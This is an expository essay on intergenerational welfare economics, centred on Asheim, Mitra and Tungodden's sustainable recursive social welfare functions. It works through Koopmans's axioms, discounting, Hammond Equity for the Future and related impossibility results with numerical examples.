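# Sustainable recursive social welfare functions: Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden on justice between generations

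## Koopmans's axioms and the trouble with discounting

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2012), the economists Geir Asheim, Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden ask which ethical criterion should govern choices that affect the present generation and infinitely many later ones. They propose a class of welfare functions that give weight to the present generation's well-being only when the present is worse off than the future.

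Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden hope to replace discounted utilitarianism (DU), the criterion economists normally use to judge long-term policy. DU gives each generation a utility, a number for the value of its well-being, multiplies it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 once for every generation of delay, and adds up the results. With δ at 0.9, a unit of utility counts for 0.9 if it goes to the next generation, 0.81 to the one after, and about 0.005 to people fifty generations away. Frank Ramsey complained in 1928, in a passage that Jonsson and Voorneveld quote, that this practice is "ethically indefensible" and "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

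In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) gave discounting a much better defence. He showed that simple postulates about how to rank infinite futures imply impatience, at least for broad classes of cases, without assuming that the future counts for less. Many economists have read this result as the definitive case for DU. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2012) aims to weaken that reading from within Koopmans's own framework.

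Tungodden and Asheim (2004) circulated a first working paper, *Do Koopmans’ postulates lead to discounted utilitarianism?*, in December of that year. They showed that variations on the postulates admit a wider class of social preferences than DU. They also introduced an equity condition, Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF), which says roughly that if the present generation is better off than later ones, a sacrifice it makes that benefits all of them does not make things worse. Mitra had joined them by July 2006, when *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* appeared as a University of Oslo memorandum (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2006) that already contained the main theorems and their proofs. *Economic Theory* published the article online in 2010 and in print in February 2012.

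### Streams and five conditions for ranking them

A stream is an infinite sequence of numbers (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), one for the well-being of each generation, starting with the present one. A tail is what remains of a stream after removing the first generation or the first few. Well-being in each stream stays between some floor and some ceiling.

The numbers must allow comparisons of level across generations, so if generation three has 5 and generation seven has 4, generation three is better off. They need not measure the size of differences, so the step from 4 to 5 might be a bigger or smaller improvement than the step from 1 to 2.

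A social welfare function gives every stream a number, its welfare, with higher numbers for socially better streams. Some sensible-looking rankings of streams cannot be represented by any such function, so Asheim and colleagues start from the ranking and ask what conditions on it guarantee that a function exists.

They first require the ranking to be complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Completeness means that the ranking compares every pair, which is a substantial requirement when the streams are infinite. For example, the overtaking criterion, an older rule, prefers the stream whose running total eventually stays ahead. The running totals of (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, and those of (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 1, 3, 3, 5, 5. The lead switches at every step, so the rule cannot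 rank the two streams.

Restricted Continuity rules out abrupt reversals, but only near streams that are constant from the second generation on. For example, if (4.1, 3, 3, …), (4.01, 3, 3, …), (4.001, 3, 3, …) and so on are all at least as good as some other stream, then (4, 3, 3, …) must be too. Koopmans's continuity postulate applies near every stream. The weaker version matters because some of the welfare functions that Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden defend would fail Koopmans's.

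Under Independent Future, two streams that give the present generation the same well-being are ranked as their tails would be if the next generation were the first. So (4, 2, 6, 6, …) is at least as good as (4, 3, 3, 3, …) exactly when (2, 6, 6, …) is at least as good as (3, 3, 3, …). Most of the condition's content comes from Koopmans's stationarity postulate, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls "the famous and most debatable one" in the set. It is therefore a little surprising that Asheim and colleagues keep it and look for the trouble elsewhere.

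Monotonicity is the mild requirement that raising somebody's well-being must not make a stream worse. For example, (3, 3, 4, 3, 3, …) may tie with (3, 3, 3, …) but may not rank below it.

Restricted Dominance is the only one of the five conditions that forces a strict preference. Lowering the present generation's utility in a constant stream makes the stream worse, so (1, 3, 3, …) ranks strictly below (3, 3, 3, …). The condition does not determine whether (5, 3, 3, …) ranks above (3, 3, 3, …) or equals it, and the paper's alternative to DU depends entirely on leaving this open.

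### From the conditions to a recursive function

The basic representation result, Proposition 2 of the memorandum, is that a ranking meets these five conditions if and only if some monotone welfare function W represents it and has the form

W(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = V(U(x₀), W(x₁, x₂, …)),

where U is a continuous, increasing utility function and a constant stream (z, z, z, …) has welfare U(z). In words, the welfare of a stream depends on just two numbers, the utility of the present generation and the welfare of the tail. V, the aggregator, combines them. The form is recursive because the tail is itself a stream, so the same V applies to it, and to its tail, and so on.

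The proof that the conditions lead to this form is short. Monotonicity and Restricted Continuity ensure that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, and Restricted Dominance ensures that there is only one such constant stream. For example, (3, 3, 3, …) is no better than (3, 5, 5, …) by Monotonicity, and (3, 5, 5, …) is strictly worse than (5, 5, 5, …) by Restricted Dominance, so 3 forever is strictly worse than 5 forever. The same argument shows that no two different constant streams are equally good. The level of the equally good constant stream can therefore serve as the measure of a stream's welfare. By Independent Future, when the present is held fixed, a better tail makes a better stream and equally good tails make equally good streams, so a stream's welfare depends only on the present level and the welfare of the tail.

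The conditions give the aggregator four properties, with u for the present generation's utility and w for the welfare of the tail:

- V(u, w) is continuous in u and w together.
- A higher u never lowers V(u, w).
- A higher w always raises V(u, w).
- V(u, w) is below w when u is below w, and equals w when u equals w.

When u is above w, these properties imply only that V(u, w) is at least w. DU is one member of the family, with V(u, w) = (1−δ)u + δw. If δ is 0.9 and utility equals well-being, then (2, 5, 5, …) has welfare 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7, and (8, 5, 5, …) has welfare 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3. The poor present lowers welfare below the tail's level of 5, as the five conditions require. The rich present raises it above 5, which the conditions allow but do not require.

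### How Independent Present produces discounting

Koopmans derived DU from the general recursive form by adding one condition, his Postulate 3′a, which Asheim and colleagues call Independent Present. Under this condition, if two streams differ only in the first two generations, their ranking does not depend on the tail they share. So anyone who prefers (3, 6, 5, 5, …) to (4, 4, 5, 5, …) must also prefer (3, 6, 1, 1, …) to (4, 4, 1, 1, …).

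Independent Present is very strong when combined with Independent Future. Suppose that (a, s) is at least as good as (b, s), where a and b are levels of well-being for the present generation and s is the tail that follows. Independent Future implies that (c, a, s) is at least as good as (c, b, s) for any level c. These two streams differ only within their first two generations, so Independent Present lets us replace s with any other tail s′. Independent Future then lets us remove c, so (a, s′) is at least as good as (b, s′). The ranking of levels of well-being for the present therefore cannot depend on how later generations fare.

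The same kind of argument covers the second generation, the first two generations together, and the tails, so a standard theorem on separable rankings, due to Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, applies. A sum can represent a ranking if the ranking involves at least three components, each component matters, and the ranking within any group of components is independent of the others. Here the components are the first generation, the second generation and everything later.

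Independent Future also requires the terms from the second generation onward to rank tails the same way the full sum ranks streams, because it treats a tail as a stream. Two sums that produce the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. Here the scale factor is δ, so moving the same well-being one generation later multiplies its contribution by δ, whichever generation one starts from. Since the welfare of a constant stream must equal its constant utility, the weights must be 1−δ on the present and δ on the tail. δ lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the present and the tail both matter.

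So the aggregator is linear, W(stream) = (1−δ)U(x₀) + δW(tail). Applying the formula to the tail, and then to the tail's tail, gives

W(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = (1−δ)[U(x₀) + δU(x₁) + δ²U(x₂) + …],

which is DU. Proposition 9 in the memorandum establishes the linear form (and shows that a condition weaker than Restricted Dominance will do, namely that the present generation's well-being matters in at least one comparison). Proposition 10 adds that no other monotone function satisfies the linear rule for the same U and δ. If a second one existed, the gap between the two would grow by a factor of 1/δ with each generation removed, and would eventually exceed the whole range of utilities in the stream.

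HET Website draws an ethical lesson from Koopmans's result, that discounting is needed to protect the first generation. Unless the ranking is sensitive to that generation, a planner could starve it to death for tiny gains to everyone later. On its account, either all generations count equally and no single one counts, or they all count and later ones count for less. But the derivation above shows that there are other options. Restricted Dominance already makes the present count for a large family of aggregators, most of them not linear. Only Independent Present narrows this family to DU, and Asheim and colleagues go on to reject that condition.

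### Discounting in an economy that runs on a finite resource

Even if DU's axioms look reasonable, Asheim and colleagues hold that an unacceptable outcome is a reason to re-examine them. They follow John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements about particular cases correct each other. They therefore think one should test a criterion for justice between generations both by the conditions it rests on and by the outcomes it selects in particular economic environments. They count Koopmans, in a 1967 paper, among the supporters of this view.

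They have in mind the Dasgupta-Heal-Solow model, based on work that Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, and separately Robert Solow, published in 1974. The economy produces output from capital and a natural resource with a fixed stock, such as oil. Each generation divides output between consumption and new capital. Because the stock is finite, extraction must fall towards zero, but if capital can replace the resource well enough, a society that keeps investing can hold consumption constant for ever.

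That path is not optimal under DU. As the flow of the resource shrinks, an extra unit of capital adds less and less to output. If r is the return on investment over one generation, taking a little consumption from this generation and investing it for an equally well-off next generation raises the discounted sum only if δ(1+r) > 1. With δ at 0.99, r must be above about 1 per cent. Once the return falls permanently below that threshold, the discounted sum is highest when each generation consumes less than the one before, with consumption falling towards zero.

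Choosing a δ closer to 1 postpones the decline but does not prevent it, since the return eventually falls below any positive threshold. The decline therefore occurs for every δ below 1, even where consumption could have stayed constant. This objection depends on the economy, because the same inequality makes DU recommend growth where the return on capital stays high. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden find it hard to justify a criterion that does not protect distant generations when productivity falls too low, and they argue that their own functions do better in this model.

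### Dictatorship of the present

Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) put the worry about distant generations into axioms in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*. She proposed that neither the present nor the future should play a dictatorial role in a society's choices over time.

"The present" here means any finite number of early generations, however large. Asheim and colleagues adapt her definition. In their version, the present is a dictator if, whenever the ranking places one stream strictly above another, there is some generation after which one could replace both tails with anything within fixed bounds on well-being and the ranking would not change. No dictatorship of the present requires at least one strict ranking to depend on the unending future.

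DU fails the condition, and Chichilnisky (2010) explains why in *Sustainable development*. When utilities have an upper bound, the discounted sum of everything beyond a sufficiently distant generation is smaller than any given positive amount. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.9, and one stream's welfare exceeds another's by 0.01. The generations from T onwards have a combined weight of δ to the power T, so replacing both tails can shift the comparison by at most twice that amount. After the first 51 generations this is less than 0.01, so nothing that happens to later generations can change the result. If δ is 0.99, the same is true after 528 generations.

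DU gives every generation a positive weight. If two streams differ only in the thousandth generation, DU ranks the stream where that generation is better off above the other. But the first thousand or so generations are enough to settle that comparison too. The number of generations needed varies from pair to pair and is always finite.

The condition of no dictatorship of the future reverses the roles of early and late generations. The future is a dictator if every strict ranking survives any change to the well-being of early generations, again within fixed bounds. A rule that ranks streams only by their long-run average has this defect, since misery in the first million generations doesn't change the average. Within the framework above, the condition is weak. Given completeness, transitivity and Independent Future, it holds exactly when the present generation's well-being matters in at least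 one comparison, which Restricted Dominance guarantees.

Chichilnisky meets both conditions by adding two terms, a discounted sum of utilities and a term that depends only on the long run. Either term alone would be a dictatorship. Their sum is not, but it violates Independent Future. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the second term is the level at which utility finally settles. The stream (1, 1, 0, 0, …) scores 1.5 on the first term and 0 on the second. A stream with twenty generations at 0 and all later ones at 1 scores almost nothing on the first and 1 on the second, so it ranks lower. If the same generation, at 0, is added to the front of both streams, the first stream's total drops to 0.75 while the second's stays just above 1, and the ranking flips. To satisfy Independent Future as well as both of Chichilnisky's conditions, Asheim and colleagues needed a different construction.

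## Hammond Equity for the Future and what it costs

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden build their alternative to DU on a single equity condition, Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF). It compares streams in which the present generation has one level of well-being and all later generations share a lower one. For any levels x > y > v > z, HEF requires that (x, z, z, …) is not better than (y, v, v, …). In the second stream, the present generation has x − y less than in the first and each later generation has v − z more, but the present generation is still better off than those after it.

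For example, suppose the present generation has 10 and every later generation has 2, and the present generation could give up 2 so that every later one gains 2. HEF implies that (10, 2, 2, …) is not better than (8, 4, 4, …), but DU can rank the first stream higher. With utility equal to well-being and δ at 0.4, the first stream has welfare 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the second has 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. A δ of 0.4 is roughly equivalent to discounting utility at 3 per cent a year over a 30-year generation.

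Raising δ doesn't remove the conflict. With δ at 0.99, DU favours (8, 4, 4, …) over (10, 2, 2, …). But if the later generations gain only 0.01 each, DU favours (10, 2, 2, …), which scores 2.08, over (8, 2.01, 2.01, …), which scores about 2.07. For every δ below 1, a small enough gain makes DU violate HEF.

### How HEF follows from older equity conditions

Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF) is named after Hammond Equity, a condition that Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Hammond Equity applies to two streams that differ for only two generations, where the same one of the two is worse off in both streams. The stream that gives that generation more must be at least as good. So if one generation falls from 100 to 3 while another rises from 2 to 2.01, the change makes things no worse. Many people find this too extreme, since a tiny gain to one generation outweighs a huge loss to another. HEF also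 allows a tiny gain per generation to outweigh a large loss, but infinitely many generations receive the gain.

This difference is why HEF follows from much milder principles. By Proposition 3 of the 2006 memorandum, any one of three conditions implies HEF if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Monotonicity.

The quickest way to derive Hammond Equity for the Future is from Hammond Equity and Monotonicity. Hammond Equity implies that (8, 4, 2, 2, …) is at least as good as (10, 2, 2, 2, …), and Monotonicity implies that (8, 4, 4, 4, …) is at least as good as (8, 4, 2, 2, …). By transitivity, (8, 4, 4, 4, …) is at least as good as (10, 2, 2, 2, …), as Hammond Equity for the Future requires.

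The Pigou-Dalton principle is weaker because it covers only transfers without loss. If a better-off generation gives some amount to a worse-off one, which receives all of it and does not end up ahead, the result is at least as good. For example, if the present generation in (10, 2, 2, …) transfers 1 to each of the next three, the result is (7, 3, 3, 3, 2, …), which is at least as good as the original. Every generation has more in (8, 4, 4, …), so by Monotonicity that stream is at least as good as (7, 3, 3, 3, 2, …), and therefore at least as good as (10, 2, 2, …). If each later generation gained only 0.01, as in (8, 2.01, 2.01, …), the same argument would take 200 transfers of 0.01, and there are always enough later generations to receive them.

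Lorenz domination, the third condition, compares running totals that start from the worst-off generation. In the example, the first four generations have 16 in total both before and after the three transfers. Their running totals are 2, 4, 6, 16 before the transfers and 3, 6, 9, 16 afterwards. The second distribution's running totals are never lower, so it is at least as good. The rest of the argument follows from Monotonicity.

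The last two derivations require a scale on which differences in well-being are meaningful, but any such scale works. Stretching or squeezing it changes the number of transfers in the argument but not the order of x, y, v and z. HEF itself requires only comparisons of levels of well-being.

Both utilitarians and egalitarians can therefore accept HEF. Utilitarians who don't discount can accept it because the sacrifice raises total utility over any sufficiently long period, and egalitarians can because it helps the worse-off and narrows the gap. HEF does not apply when the present is worse off than the future, which is where the two views disagree. An undiscounted utilitarian would still accept a sacrifice that helps everyone later, but an egalitarian who gives absolute priority to the worst-off would reject it.

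HEF doesn't imply any of the three older conditions, which is an advantage. Alcantud (2013), in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, reported that strict inequality aversion is incompatible with numerical welfare functions in nearly all cases, even if the functions are discontinuous. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, found the exact boundary for the version of Hammond Equity that requires strict improvement. A numerical function can satisfy that version only if the possible levels of well-being are countable, so they cannot include every value in an interval.

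### Why a better-off present stops counting

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2007) describe a drawback of HEF in their book chapter *A New Equity Condition for Infinite Utility Streams*. Combined with continuity, HEF rules out any sensitivity to the present generation's well-being when that generation is better off than future ones.

The first of the proof's two steps keeps the present's sacrifice fixed and shrinks the gain to later generations. By HEF, (10, 2, 2, …) is no better than (8, 2.1, 2.1, …), (8, 2.01, 2.01, …), (8, 2.001, 2.001, …) and so on. These streams approach (8, 2, 2, …), so by Restricted Continuity (10, 2, 2, …) is no better than (8, 2, 2, …) either. The same argument works with any level between 2 and 10 in place of 8.

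The stream (10, 2, 2, …) is no better than (3, 2, 2, …), (2.1, 2, 2, …), (2.01, 2, 2, …) and so on as the first generation's level falls towards 2. Continuity then implies that it is no better than (2, 2, 2, …). By Monotonicity it is also no worse, so the two streams are equally good.

Strong Pareto therefore fails. Under this principle, which most economists are very reluctant to give up, a stream is strictly better if some generation gains and none loses. If a fire takes the present generation from 10 to 2 and benefits nobody, a ranking that satisfies HEF and continuity treats the outcome as just as good as before, and so provides no reason to prevent the fire.

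Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden reply that continuity has ethical content of its own. Suppose we drop continuity, keep HEF and insist that (10, 2, 2, …) is strictly better than (8, 2, 2, …). Then an arbitrarily small gain for each later generation, such as one millionth, is enough to make the present's sacrifice of 2 acceptable, but with no gain the same sacrifice makes things worse.

That reply should persuade people who think that small differences in everyone's well-being are small differences overall. But an undiscounted utilitarian has a principled reason to reject it. A millionth each for infinitely many generations adds up to an infinite total, and zero each adds up to zero, so the jump in the ranking matches a jump in total well-being. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a change in an infinite stream by its size for each generation or by its sum.

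Dropping continuity alone would not make Strong Pareto compatible with HEF if we still want a numerical welfare function. For each level z between 2 and 4, Strong Pareto requires (10, z, z, …) to have higher welfare than (8, z, z, …), so there is a gap between the two numbers. If v is a higher level in the same range, HEF implies that (10, z, z, …) is no better than (8, v, v, …), so the gap for z lies entirely below the gap for v. The gaps therefore don't overlap, and each contains a different rational number. But there are uncountably many levels between 2 and 4 and only countably many rationals, so no numerical welfare function can satisfy both conditions.

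### Equal treatment and the Pareto principle

Finite anonymity is a more direct condition of fairness to later generations than HEF, which may seem roundabout. It requires that rearranging the well-being of any finite number of generations leave a stream equally good. DU violates it, because moving a good life to a later date lowers the discounted sum.

Anonymity conflicts with Strong Pareto in much the same way as HEF does. In 1965 Peter Diamond published a theorem, also named after Menahem Yaari, showing that no continuous ranking can satisfy both. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical function can satisfy both, even if it is discontinuous.

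Basu and Mitra's argument needs only two levels of well-being, 0 and 1. They list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number r between 0 and 1, they build a stream that gives generation n a 1 if the nth fraction is below r and a 0 otherwise. Raising one generation in this stream from 0 to 1 must increase welfare, so each r has a gap between the welfare values of the original and improved streams. If s is greater than r, the stream for s has infinitely many additional 1s, so it ranks above even the improved stream for r, after swapping two generations if necessary. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap, and again there are too many of them.

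Within Koopmans's framework, anonymity fails even without Strong Pareto. Suppose that (1, 3, 3, …) is as good as the constant stream at level c. By Restricted Dominance, c is below 3. Adding a generation at level c to the front of both streams gives (c, 1, 3, 3, …) and (c, c, c, …), which are equally good by Independent Future. Swapping the first two generations of (c, 1, 3, 3, …) gives (1, c, 3, 3, …). Its tail, (c, 3, 3, …), is worse than (3, 3, 3, …), so the whole stream is worse than (1, 3, 3, …), and hence worse than (c, c, c, …). The swap has therefore made the stream worse, which violates anonymity.

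This argument relies on continuity to obtain the level c. Geir Asheim, Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra proved a related impossibility in 2021 under a very weak continuity condition and conjectured that it would hold without that condition. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti refuted the conjecture with an explicit function in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (2026).

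They take levels of well-being between 0 and 1 and list the fractions in that range as cutoffs, starting with 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. For each cutoff they count the generations below it, which may be infinitely many. To compare two streams, they find the first cutoff where the counts differ and prefer the stream with the lower count. They then use nested intervals to give each stream a number that reflects this ranking. Rearranging generations leaves every count unchanged, and adding the same first generation to two streams raises their counts at the same cutoffs, so anonymity and Independent Future both hold. The argument above does not apply to this function because some streams have no equally good constant stream. For example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, …) has exactly one generation below 1/2, while a constant stream's counts are always zero or infinite.

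The function is highly discontinuous, as the welfare of a constant stream jumps whenever its level crosses a fraction. It still gives no weight to the present being better off than the future. It ranks (0.9, 0.2, 0.2, …) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, …) equally because they have the same counts at every cutoff.

A weaker efficiency condition does not help much either. Weak Pareto requires a strict improvement only when every generation gains. Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra proved in 2011 that a numerical function can satisfy both Weak Pareto and anonymity only if the set of possible levels contains no copy of the integers, that is, no sequence of levels that continues endlessly both up and down. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, proved that the same restriction applies to a slightly stronger condition, which requires a strict improvement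 whenever nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. The levels 1, 2, 3, … meet the restriction because there is a lowest level, but the interval of levels used in Koopmans's framework does not.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings can be both anonymous and strongly Paretian. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, strengthened this result by constructing rankings that place one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs, contrary to an earlier claim by William Zame. Both proofs rely on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Several authors have shown that any such proof needs this axiom or something like it, so nobody can write down one of these rankings and use it to compare policies.

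### Three ways out

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden keep continuity and weaken efficiency. They replace Strong Pareto with Monotonicity and Restricted Dominance, so a loss to the present counts when the present is worse off than a constant future. A much worse way to weaken efficiency is to rank streams by the lowest level to which well-being keeps returning in the long run. Dubey and Laguzzi, in their paper on Hammond Equity, note that this rule satisfies full Hammond Equity and Monotonicity. The rule is a dictatorship of the future, which Restricted Dominance excludes.

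A second option is to give up both continuity and numerical representation. Leximin and undiscounted utilitarianism are then admissible again, by Proposition 13 of the memorandum. Leximin compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2007) studies rankings that satisfy Strong Pareto, anonymity and a strict transfer principle. By Proposition 3, all such rankings also satisfy HEF. The usual forms of leximin and undiscounted utilitarianism leave some infinite streams unranked, and completing them while preserving anonymity requires the axiom of choice.

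Someone who wants only HEF and Strong Pareto can avoid that difficulty by ranking streams first by one of the continuous functions that Asheim and colleagues propose, then using DU to break ties. The fire would then count as making things worse, because DU would break the tie between the two streams. This ranking is complete and satisfies Independent Future, but not continuity or anonymity. It seems to answer the objection about wasted well-being while giving up fairly little, at least for anyone who doesn't need a single number for each stream.

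The third option, which Zuber and Asheim proposed in *Justifying social discounting* (2012), is to discount by rank instead of date. Their criterion reorders a stream from the worst-off generation to the best-off and then applies discounted weights, so the worst-off generation gets the most weight whenever it lives. If well-being never falls over time, reordering changes nothing and the criterion coincides with DU. Discounting then expresses an aversion to inequality between generations. A more inequality-averse society has a higher discount rate when later generations are better off.

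Rank-discounting satisfies anonymity, but it does not restore Strong Pareto. It weights generations in order from worst off to best off, so in (10, 2, 2, …) the infinitely many generations at 2 come before the one at 10, which gets no weight. The stream therefore scores the same as (2, 2, 2, …). The criterion also violates Independent Future. With δ at 0.5 and utility equal to well-being, (1, 3, 3, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both score 2. If a generation at 2 is added to the start of each, the first stream becomes (2, 1, 3, 3, …), which is reordered as (1, 2, 3, 3, …) and scores 1.75, while the second still scores 2. The present generation would therefore prefer the constant future, but the next generation, using the same criterion, would be indifferent. Whether this is worse than treating dates unequally depends on how much one values plans that later generations have no reason to revise.

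### Discounting for the risk of extinction

Humanity could die out, which might make all of this unnecessary. If each generation has a 97 per cent chance of being followed by another, a planner who values all lives equally should still multiply the next generation's utility by 0.97, the following generation's by 0.94, and so on. The result has the same form as DU, but δ is a probability of survival and reflects no bias against later people.

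Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, defended this approach from behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know which generation they belong to. (Chichilnisky also proposed the dictatorship conditions, and Hammond Equity is named after Hammond.) The paper showed that expected total utility is a coherent objective that stays consistent over time if utility is bounded and survival probabilities fall fast enough for the expected number of people who ever live to be finite.

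Their argument does make DU and HEF disagree less in practice. With δ at 0.97, DU strongly favours (8, 4, 4, …) over (10, 2, 2, …). The two still disagree about small gains to later generations, because the expected number of those generations is only about 32. A gain of 0.05 for each adds up to about 1.6 in expectation, less than the 2 that the present generation gives up. A utilitarian can reasonably say that HEF is wrong here because it assumes an infinite line of beneficiaries who will probably never exist.

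Hammond Equity for the Future is a condition on futures that are certain to happen, so the probability of extinction is no basis for ranking them. Someone who objects to a rich generation refusing a small sacrifice for poorer ones, when all are certain to live, will have the same objection after learning about the risk of asteroids. Extinction discounting also adds up utilities, so people who want to give the worse-off extra priority need a further argument to accept it.

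The veil-of-ignorance argument also requires the expected number of people to be finite. If generations do not shrink, even a 1 per cent chance that humanity never dies out makes that number infinite, and the argument no longer applies. Chichilnisky and colleagues also treat the extinction process as exogenous, so their result does not cover cases where the present generation can change the odds of survival. Their case for discounting is strong when δ reflects only an unavoidable and persistent risk, but it does not justify the much lower values of δ that produce the starkest conflicts with HEF. In an economy that depends on a finite resource, any constant δ below 1 still makes declining consumption optimal for the generations that do survive.

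## The welfare function and the axiom it gives up

Adding HEF to the five basic conditions changes only one property of the aggregator. Under the basic conditions alone, V(u, w) is at least w when the present generation's utility u is above the tail's welfare w. With HEF, it is exactly w (Proposition 6), so the present generation's utility counts only when it is below w. Asheim and colleagues call a function with such an aggregator a sustainable recursive social welfare function.

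The proof builds on the result that, under HEF and continuity, a better-off present adds nothing to a constant stream, so (10, 2, 2, …) is only as good as (2, 2, 2, …). Every tail is as good as some constant stream, and by Independent Future we can swap one for the other, so a better-off present adds nothing in front of any tail. Conversely, every function of this kind satisfies HEF. For example, it gives (10, 2, 2, …) the same welfare as (2, 2, 2, …) and (8, 4, 4, …) the same welfare as (4, 4, 4, …). It therefore ranks (8, 4, 4, …) strictly higher than (10, 2, 2, …), while HEF requires only that it be at least as good.

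The simplest case is sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU):

V(u, w) = (1−δ)u + δw if u is below w, and V(u, w) = w otherwise.

With δ at 0.9 and utility equal to well-being, (2, 5, 5, …) has welfare 4.7, the same as under DU. But (8, 5, 5, …) has welfare 5, compared with 5.3 under DU, and (1000, 5, 5, …) also has welfare 5.

### Working backwards from the far future

To calculate the welfare of a stream from the formula, we need the welfare of its tail, which requires the welfare of the tail's tail, and so on without end. Proposition 7 shows how to avoid this regress, for SDU and for every other aggregator of the same kind.

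The construction starts from the limit inferior of the utilities, which is roughly the lowest level to which they keep returning. For 2, 6, 2, 6, … it is 2. The construction treats this value as the welfare of the tail starting at a distant generation T, then applies the aggregator to generation T−1, then to T−2, and so on back to the present. This gives a provisional welfare figure for the whole stream. The construction then repeats these steps with a later T.

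If δ is 0.6 and the utilities are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, they rise towards 1, so the limit inferior is 1. Starting the calculation at generation 1 gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Starting at generation 2 gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 for the tail, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the whole stream. The next two figures are 0.444 and about 0.433, and the sequence converges to 3/7, or about 0.429. In general, the figures can't rise as the starting generation T gets later, because including one more generation either lowers the starting value or leaves it unchanged. They also can't fall below the lowest utility in the stream, so they always converge.

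Since V(u, w) never exceeds w, welfare never falls from one tail of a stream to the next. It converges to the limit inferior of the stream's utilities. If it converged to anything lower, all sufficiently distant generations would have utilities above that limit by some margin, and by Monotonicity the tail's welfare would be above it too. If it converged to anything higher, utilities would repeatedly drop below that limit by some margin, and each drop would put welfare at that date a fixed amount below the limit.

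Welfare never falls along any stream, but this doesn't guarantee sustainability. In the stream (100, 1, 1, …), the first generation uses up nearly everything. Welfare is therefore low from the beginning, at 1, and doesn't fall later.

### Can two functions share an aggregator?

Asheim and colleagues proved in Proposition 8 that an aggregator determines the welfare function if the aggregator has a property called weak time perspective, which Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson introduced in 1964. The SDU aggregator has this property because raising the tail's welfare never raises the whole stream's welfare by more. Suppose two functions with the SDU aggregator differed by 0.1 on some stream. They would then differ by at least 0.1 on its tail, on the tail's tail, and so on. But both approach the same limit inferior along these tails, so the difference must vanish.

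(The general property allows a rescaling of welfare first.) The 2012 article left open whether uniqueness could fail without it. It can, as an example shows. Let well-being and utility both run from 0 to 1. When u is below w, let V(u, w) be the smaller of these two numbers:

- the larger of 2w − 1 and (u + w)/2
- w − (1 − u)(w − u)/4

Otherwise let V(u, w) = w. This aggregator is continuous, never falls when u rises, always rises with w, and is below w exactly when u is below w. For the utilities 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … the backward construction gives a welfare of about 0.69. If we instead start each round from the lowest utility still to come, the provisional figures are 0, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328, … and rise to 1/3. Both procedures produce a monotone function that satisfies the recursive formula and gives every constant stream a welfare equal to its constant utility. But this stream is better than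 1/2 for ever only under the first procedure.

Uniqueness fails here because a small rise in the tail's welfare can raise the whole stream's welfare by twice as much. The second function is also unattractive because setting every generation from the twentieth onwards to 1 moves welfare from 1/3 to about 0.69, even though nobody's well-being changes by more than about a millionth. Restricted Continuity permits this because the stream is not constant from the second generation on. Koopmans's full continuity postulate would exclude it, and Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden showed that at most one function per aggregator, the one built from the limit inferior, can satisfy that postulate. None of this matters for SDU, because its function is unique.

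### Why neither the present nor the future dictates

Sustainable recursive functions meet both of Chichilnisky's conditions. Restricted Dominance rules out a dictatorship of the future, and the following argument rules out a dictatorship of the present. Suppose one stream is strictly better than another, and z is a level no higher than any in either stream. If we set every generation after the first T to z in both streams, the first T generations are all at least as well off as the future, so none of them counts, and both streams have the same welfare as a constant stream of z. The strict ranking therefore becomes a tie, however large T is. Chichilnisky's condition requires only one strict ranking to depend on the infinite future, and under these functions every strict ranking does.

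SDU protects distant people against being poorer than their predecessors, but it does little to make them richer. In a stream where well-being never falls, no generation is better off than its tail, so SDU always uses the discounting half of its formula and coincides with DU. Among such streams, the far future has the same vanishing weight as it does under DU.

### When a gain for everyone counts for nothing

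The most awkward stream for the theory is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, with zero as the lowest possible level. Everyone is better off than in (0, 0, 0, …), yet the theory ranks the two streams as equally good. To see why, we can stop the decline at generation T, so that everyone afterwards has 1/T. The early generations are then at least as well off as the future and don't count, so the altered stream is as good as 1/T for ever. The original can't be better than that, whichever T we choose, so it can't be better than zero for ever.

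So even Weak Pareto fails. A stream with a thousand generations at 100 and everyone afterwards at 0 also has welfare 0. If we represent extinction as zero well-being for all later generations, every history that ends in extinction has the same welfare, however long and good it was. This seems to me a much more serious problem than the harmonic-looking stream, which few people will ever have to evaluate.

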